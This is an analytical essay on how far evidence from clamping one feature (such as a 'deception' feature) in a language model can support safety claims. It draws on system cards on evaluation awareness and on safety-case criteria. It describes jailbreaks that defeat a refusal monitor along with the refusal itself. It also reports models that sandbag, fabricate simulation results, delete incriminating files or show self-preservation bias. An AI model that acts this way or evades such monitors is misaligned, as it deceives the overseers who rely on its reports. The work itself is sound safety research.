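Suppose a model gives deceptive answers to 200 of 1,000 prompts, and to none of them with a feature clamped. If the true rate with the clamp is *p*, the chance of seeing no deception in 1,000 independent prompts is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 0.003, or 0.3%

The clamp therefore reduced the rate from about 20% to at most about 0.3%, but a rate of 0.3% would still mean 3,000 deceptive answers in a million conversations. Bringing the bound down to one in a million would take about three million prompts with no failures. If each attempt had a 0.3% chance of success, someone who tried 100 times would have a 26% chance of succeeding at least once.

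The bound applies only to prompts from the same source as the test prompts. Suppose that a second route produces the behaviour on one prompt in 10,000. A random sample of 1,000 prompts would contain no such prompt about 90% of the time, so the test would probably find no failures. The 0.3% bound would still be correct, because the true rate is 0.01%. But a user who discovered what those prompts have in common could trigger the behaviour every time.

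The calculation also assumes that the prompts are independent. Researchers often generate prompts from a few templates. Wang and colleagues used 15 for the name task. If all prompts from one template succeed or fail together, 1,000 prompts amount to only 15 trials. Even if the templates are a random sample, the upper bound is then 18%, barely below the original 20%.

The test covers one model with one clamp, so the bound no longer holds once someone trains the model further.

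### Two safeguards that each fail 5% of the time

Suppose a chat model has two safeguards, and each fails on 5% of harmful requests. If the failures are independent, both safeguards fail on 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of requests. If the safeguards always fail on the same requests, both fail on 5%, and the second adds no protection.

A small shared weakness can account for most of the joint failures. Suppose that one request in 100 disables both safeguards, and that their other failures are independent. On the remaining 99% of requests, each safeguard fails 4.04% of the time, so

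joint failure = 1% + 99% × 4.04% × 4.04% ≈ 1.16%

This is more than four times the figure for full independence.

Two safeguards that rely on the same feature are especially likely to fail together. For example, a company might combine a model's refusals with a monitor that measures activity along the refusal direction. The jailbreaks that Coalson and Hong tested reduced this activity by up to 83%. A prompt that does this could both stop the model from refusing and keep the monitor from flagging the prompt.

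Measuring joint failures is easier than arguing about whether the safeguards are independent. If each safeguard fails on 5% of harmful requests, 1,000 requests should produce two or three joint failures when the safeguards are independent and about 50 when they always fail together. The test has to use the same requests for both safeguards, because their separate failure rates would be 5% in either case. It should also include requests that attackers have designed to defeat both, because attackers will look for a shared weakness.

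### Which test supports which premise

A sound result can support a different premise from the one in doubt. The table lists the statements that each common test can support.

| Test | What it can support | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Zero, mean and resample ablation, at several strengths | The behaviour depends on the feature, and the effect does not come from one unusual replacement value | Other routes |
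| Removing several known features together | The known features do not simply stand in for one another | Features that nobody has identified |
| Conditional co-ablation, starting from the clamped feature | No tested part became more important once the feature was off | Backups that appear only after a further removal |
| Behavioural tests with the feature held off | The rate of the behaviour on a stated source of prompts | Other prompts and later versions |
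| Search for jailbreaks with the feature held off | Attackers with a given budget did not find another route | Better attacks |
| Retraining with the clamp in place | How much data it takes to rebuild the behaviour | Other training data and methods |
| Reading the feature on known cases of the behaviour | The monitor's miss rate | Cases that nobody has found |
| Testing two safeguards on the same requests | The rate of joint failure | New attacks that affect both |

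Varying the strength of an ablation can also reveal overshooting. If deception falls steadily as a developer lowers the feature from its usual value to zero, the feature is probably involved in the behaviour. If deception falls only when the developer pushes the feature far below its natural range, the model may simply have stopped working properly. Testing the model on harmless tasks at each setting helps distinguish these cases.

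None of these tests can prove that no other route exists. Finding another route disproves premise 3, but finding none is weak evidence for it unless the search is good at finding routes that do exist. A developer can measure how good it is by planting a second route in a copy of the model and running the same search on it. Liu and Chen used planted pathways in this way to check patching experiments. A search that finds most planted routes may still miss natural ones, because routes that arise in ordinary training may be more diffuse.

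Retraining tests also need a comparison with a model that never had the behaviour, like the filtered model that Shilov and colleagues used.

### Suppressed test awareness in Anthropic's system cards

Developers already suppress internal representations when they assess the safety of commercial models. The best-documented cases concern evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, which may lead it to behave better than it would in real use. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), an outside evaluator declined to give an assessment of one leading model because it so often stated that it was being tested.

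Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the report on the model's abilities and safety tests, describes an attempt to measure this effect. The team chose 14 vectors that might represent being in a test. Ten were SAE features, with labels such as "Fake or suspicious content" and "Living in a simulation or dream". The other four were differences between activations on paired prompts, such as one introducing a fictional scenario and one introducing a real one. The team steered the model away from each vector at every token and counted misaligned actions, such as deleting incriminating files while logging was off.

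| Test | Model mentioned being tested, no steering | Misaligned actions, no steering | Misaligned actions with a vector inhibited | Older model, Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenarios that tempt the model to misbehave (100 prompts) | Over 80% | 0% | 0% to 8–9%, depending on the vector | About 11% |
| Sabotage of research (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | Up to a few percent | Over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | – |

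Inhibiting any of the 14 vectors made the model mention a test less often in the first set of scenarios. Ten randomly chosen SAE features had a smaller effect on these mentions and produced no misaligned actions. Anthropic concludes that the model's good behaviour depends partly on evaluation awareness, but takes the results as a positive sign that awareness does not account for all of it.

Redundancy affects these two conclusions differently. The first requires only that some of the vectors causally affect the model's behaviour. The rise to 8 or 9 misaligned actions in 100, compared with none under random steering, is reasonable evidence that they do. Anthropic acknowledges that it can't rule out a less interesting explanation, that the vectors also contain something related to ethical behaviour. The increases in the research test are much weaker evidence, since one or two extra cases in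 50 could easily be chance.

The second conclusion assumes that the model had no other way to recognise the test. If it could still do so through a representation that the team had not inhibited, it might have continued to behave well for that reason. Its rate of misaligned actions would then be lower than that of a model that could not recognise the test. A drop in how often the model mentions tests doesn't rule this out, because a model can represent something without mentioning it.

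The card reports results for inhibiting one vector at a time. It doesn't report inhibiting several together, or checking whether other representations of testing grew stronger in response. With the vectors it already had, the team could have inhibited one and measured activity along the other 13 in later layers. It could also have trained a new classifier on those layers to see whether they still distinguished tests from real use, as Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues did after erasing part-of-speech information.

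Other results in the card suggest that the vectors covered only part of what mattered. The team collected 1,000 unsteered responses from an earlier version of the model and examined four of the SAE features. Among the responses that did not mention a test, the features distinguished good from bad behaviour only slightly better than chance. Anthropic suspects that evaluation awareness and the tendencies behind aligned behaviour are complex and have many dimensions.

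Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 reports a similar experiment with less clear results. In automated audits, inhibiting representations of evaluation awareness modestly increased misaligned behaviour, but inhibiting random features also increased it, though by less. Anthropic infers that part of the effect comes from steering itself, which puts the model in an unusual state. In tests of deception and sycophancy, inhibiting some vectors improved the model's behaviour, but random vectors sometimes produced changes of similar size.

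The same card contains an inference that depends heavily on the absence of other routes. Anthropic tested whether the model was sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming, on questions about practical biology by inhibiting representations of evaluation awareness and of refusal. The scores did not change significantly. One would expect this result if the model was doing its best, but also if it was holding back through a representation that Anthropic did not inhibit. Anthropic calls the investigation preliminary, and the result is best read as one search that did not find sandbagging.

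### Later system cards and other developers' models

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 has a full section on these experiments, including an estimate of evaluation awareness that the model does not state. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes its main finding, a modest increase in certain kinds of misaligned behaviour, especially cooperation with misuse. Anthropic says this could mean that the model is more willing to help with misuse in deployment than in tests, or that suspecting a test is part of how it recognises misuse, which would also protect against misuse in deployment.

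According to thezvi, steering reduced what Opus 4.6 wrote about being tested but, in at least some conditions, had little effect on its unspoken awareness. If so, those experiments did not show how the model behaves when it is unaware of a test. Measuring unspoken awareness after steering is close to checking for other routes to that awareness, and here some awareness seems to have remained.

*Evaluation Awareness*, by hugobowne, reports that inhibiting vectors for test awareness and related concepts in Claude Mythos Preview increased cooperation with misuse but had limited effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation. The limited effect on deception could mean that deception does not depend on test awareness, or that the inhibited vectors captured too little of that awareness. The behavioural result alone is not enough to tell which explanation is correct.

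Evaluation awareness has become more common. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations could largely distinguish tests from real use, though the effects on behaviour had so far been modest. Anthropic also reports significant rates of evaluation awareness in Claude Mythos 5, which the model did not always put into words. A monitor that read only the model's written reasoning would miss the unstated cases.

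Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 described a broader way to read activations. A natural language autoencoder turns an activation into a short written description, and a Claude-based investigator looks for differences between these descriptions and what the model wrote. In one coding session, the model wrote that it had run a simulation, but the descriptions of its activations at that point indicated that it had never run one and was making up the results.

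This method does not require choosing one feature in advance, so a behaviour is less likely to escape detection by avoiding the monitored feature. But the descriptions may omit part of an activation, as an SAE does. The investigator also worked on transcripts, mostly from an early version of the model, that behavioural monitoring had already flagged as concerning, so the results provide little evidence about problems that left no trace in behaviour. The section on these readings describes no suppression experiment, and Anthropic checked for sandbagging by reviewing 800 transcripts.

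Researchers outside Anthropic make similar inferences. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) examines whether models hid a bias towards self-preservation because they recognised that they were being tested. If so, suppressing a direction for evaluation awareness should have increased the measured bias, but it did not in either of two models. In Qwen3-30B-Thinking, steering towards or away from awareness lowered the bias from 33.2% to between 22% and 27%. Since opposite interventions had the same kind of effect, general disturbance or random variation is a plausible explanation. The experiment also does not rule out that the model could still recognise the test by other means.

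A model could detect steering and take it as a sign that it is being tested. Fonseca Rivera (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, fine-tuned seven chat models to report when someone had added a vector to their activations. The best model detected 95.5% of the additions and named the added concept 71.2% of the time, with no false alarms. Its ability came from a transformation distributed across the network, so there was no localised circuit that a developer could remove. The result undermines the assumption that ordinary models cannot notice steering, but it does not show that they do, because these models were specially trained to notice it.

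### What safety-case authors ask of interpretability evidence

Writers on safety cases welcome evidence from inside a model, but with conditions. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) states that mechanistic techniques could help construct safety cases "if thorough enough". *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* rates such evidence as strong support for arguments about why a model behaves as it does and what it can do. It also lists criteria for judging any evidence: independence, coverage, recency, reproducibility and representativeness.

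These criteria correspond closely to the weaknesses of single-feature claims. Coverage is how much of the network the team searched for other routes. Representativeness concerns the prompts, and recency matters because a result may no longer hold after the model is retrained. Reproducibility is a problem if a different SAE yields different features. The evidence should be independent, as well as the safeguards, because two tests that rely on the same direction may share the same error.

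A shared error can also come from the evaluators. *Construct Validity of Claude Opus 4.8's System Card* argues that because most of the models judging Opus 4.8 came from the same family, their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. If different models from one family label the SAE features, write the test prompts and grade the answers, these apparently separate pieces of evidence could all be wrong for the same reason.

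Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, require a safety argument to be valid (the conclusion follows from the premises), sound (the premises are also true) and indefeasible (no further information is likely to overturn it). Adding premise 3 makes a blocking claim valid, but the claim is sound only if that premise is true. It is hard to call the claim indefeasible when one newly discovered backup would overturn it.

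Barrett and colleagues also accept simplifications if the team identifies them and shows that they are true enough for the decision. "This feature controls deception" could be such a simplification. It may be true enough for a company that wants fewer false statements from a customer-service model and also checks its answers, but it would not be for an operator who planned to remove all other checks. Barrett and colleagues also ask decision-makers to state what they do not understand and whether it matters. For a clamped feature, the statement should include the reconstruction residual and the parts of the network that nobody searched.

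Readers of a safety case also need to know whether its internal evidence is about that case. *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports* (2026) tests whether audit reports written by language models rely on internal evidence from a different case. It assumes that output from an interpretability tool needs validation even when it is readable. A label such as "deception" can make a feature seem relevant even if nobody has tested the feature on the behaviour discussed in the report.

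Outside review can catch overconfidence in the narrower claims that support a safety case. In *Sabotage Risk Report Opus 4.6 Review* (2026), the evaluation organisation METR agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6's misaligned actions is very low but not negligible. However, it criticises several of the supporting claims and recommends deeper investigation of evaluation awareness. A result about a single feature would usually support one of these narrower claims, so an error in it need not change the overall conclusion if the other evidence is strong enough.

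### A narrower claim

Suppose that the developer with the clamped feature writes: "We have disabled the model's deception feature, so it cannot deceive users." The test on 1,000 prompts licenses something closer to this:

> Version 3.2 of the model gave deceptive answers to 200 of 1,000 randomly selected prompts from our customer-service test set, and to none of them when we clamped the feature to zero at every token. At 95% confidence, the rate with the clamp is below 0.3% for prompts from this source, using our grader's definition of deception. We have not tested prompts designed to get around the clamp. The result does not apply to retrained versions.

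This version is a claim about the total effect of the clamp, not about other routes. That effect already includes any compensation on those prompts, so a backup that restored some of the behaviour would have shown up in the count. The developer can therefore defend the figure without understanding the compensation.

With further tests, the developer could make the claim more useful without claiming that deception is impossible. After a search for jailbreaks, the developer could report how many attempts the attackers made and how many succeeded. After a retraining test, it could report how many examples it took to restore the behaviour.

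A team can narrow a monitoring claim in the same way, by reporting the share of known deceptive conversations in which the feature was active and how they found those conversations. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* cites a warning that classifiers which seem to detect evaluation awareness may be responding to the format of a prompt. Teams should therefore measure a monitor's miss rate on conversations that vary in format and topic.

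### What a single feature can still do

Much of the evidence for self-repair comes from experiments that remove part of a model, but companies mostly deploy models intact. Monitoring an intact model only has to account for the routes that operate in normal use, not for backups that become active only after an ablation. This reasoning does not apply to a model with a clamped feature, even if some of the compensation is an artefact of the clamp.

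Repair is also usually partial, and the remaining loss can be enough to change what a model does. For example, if a model chooses between a deceptive and an honest answer, and the deceptive one leads by *m* logits, the probability of deception is 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᵐ). If a feature contributes 3 logits to that lead and the rest of the network makes up for 70% of its loss, removing the feature lowers *m* by 0.9.

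| Original margin | Probability of deception, intact | Feature removed, no repair | Feature removed, 70% repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 88% | 27% | 75% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 8% | 40% |
| −2.0 | 12% | 1% | 5% |

Repair makes the clamp much less effective in every row. But the clamp still more than halves the probability of deception in the last row, where the model was already unlikely to deceive. A developer who used other measures to keep the margin low could get a worthwhile reduction by adding the clamp.

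Requiring a complete bottleneck would also set a standard that other safety methods rarely meet. Behavioural tests cannot prove that a behaviour is absent, and a model that never saw dangerous material in training can still learn it later. A clamp that reduces deception from 20% to below 0.3% on realistic prompts cuts that risk more than sixtyfold, and the developer can measure the reduction without knowing how many routes to deception remain.
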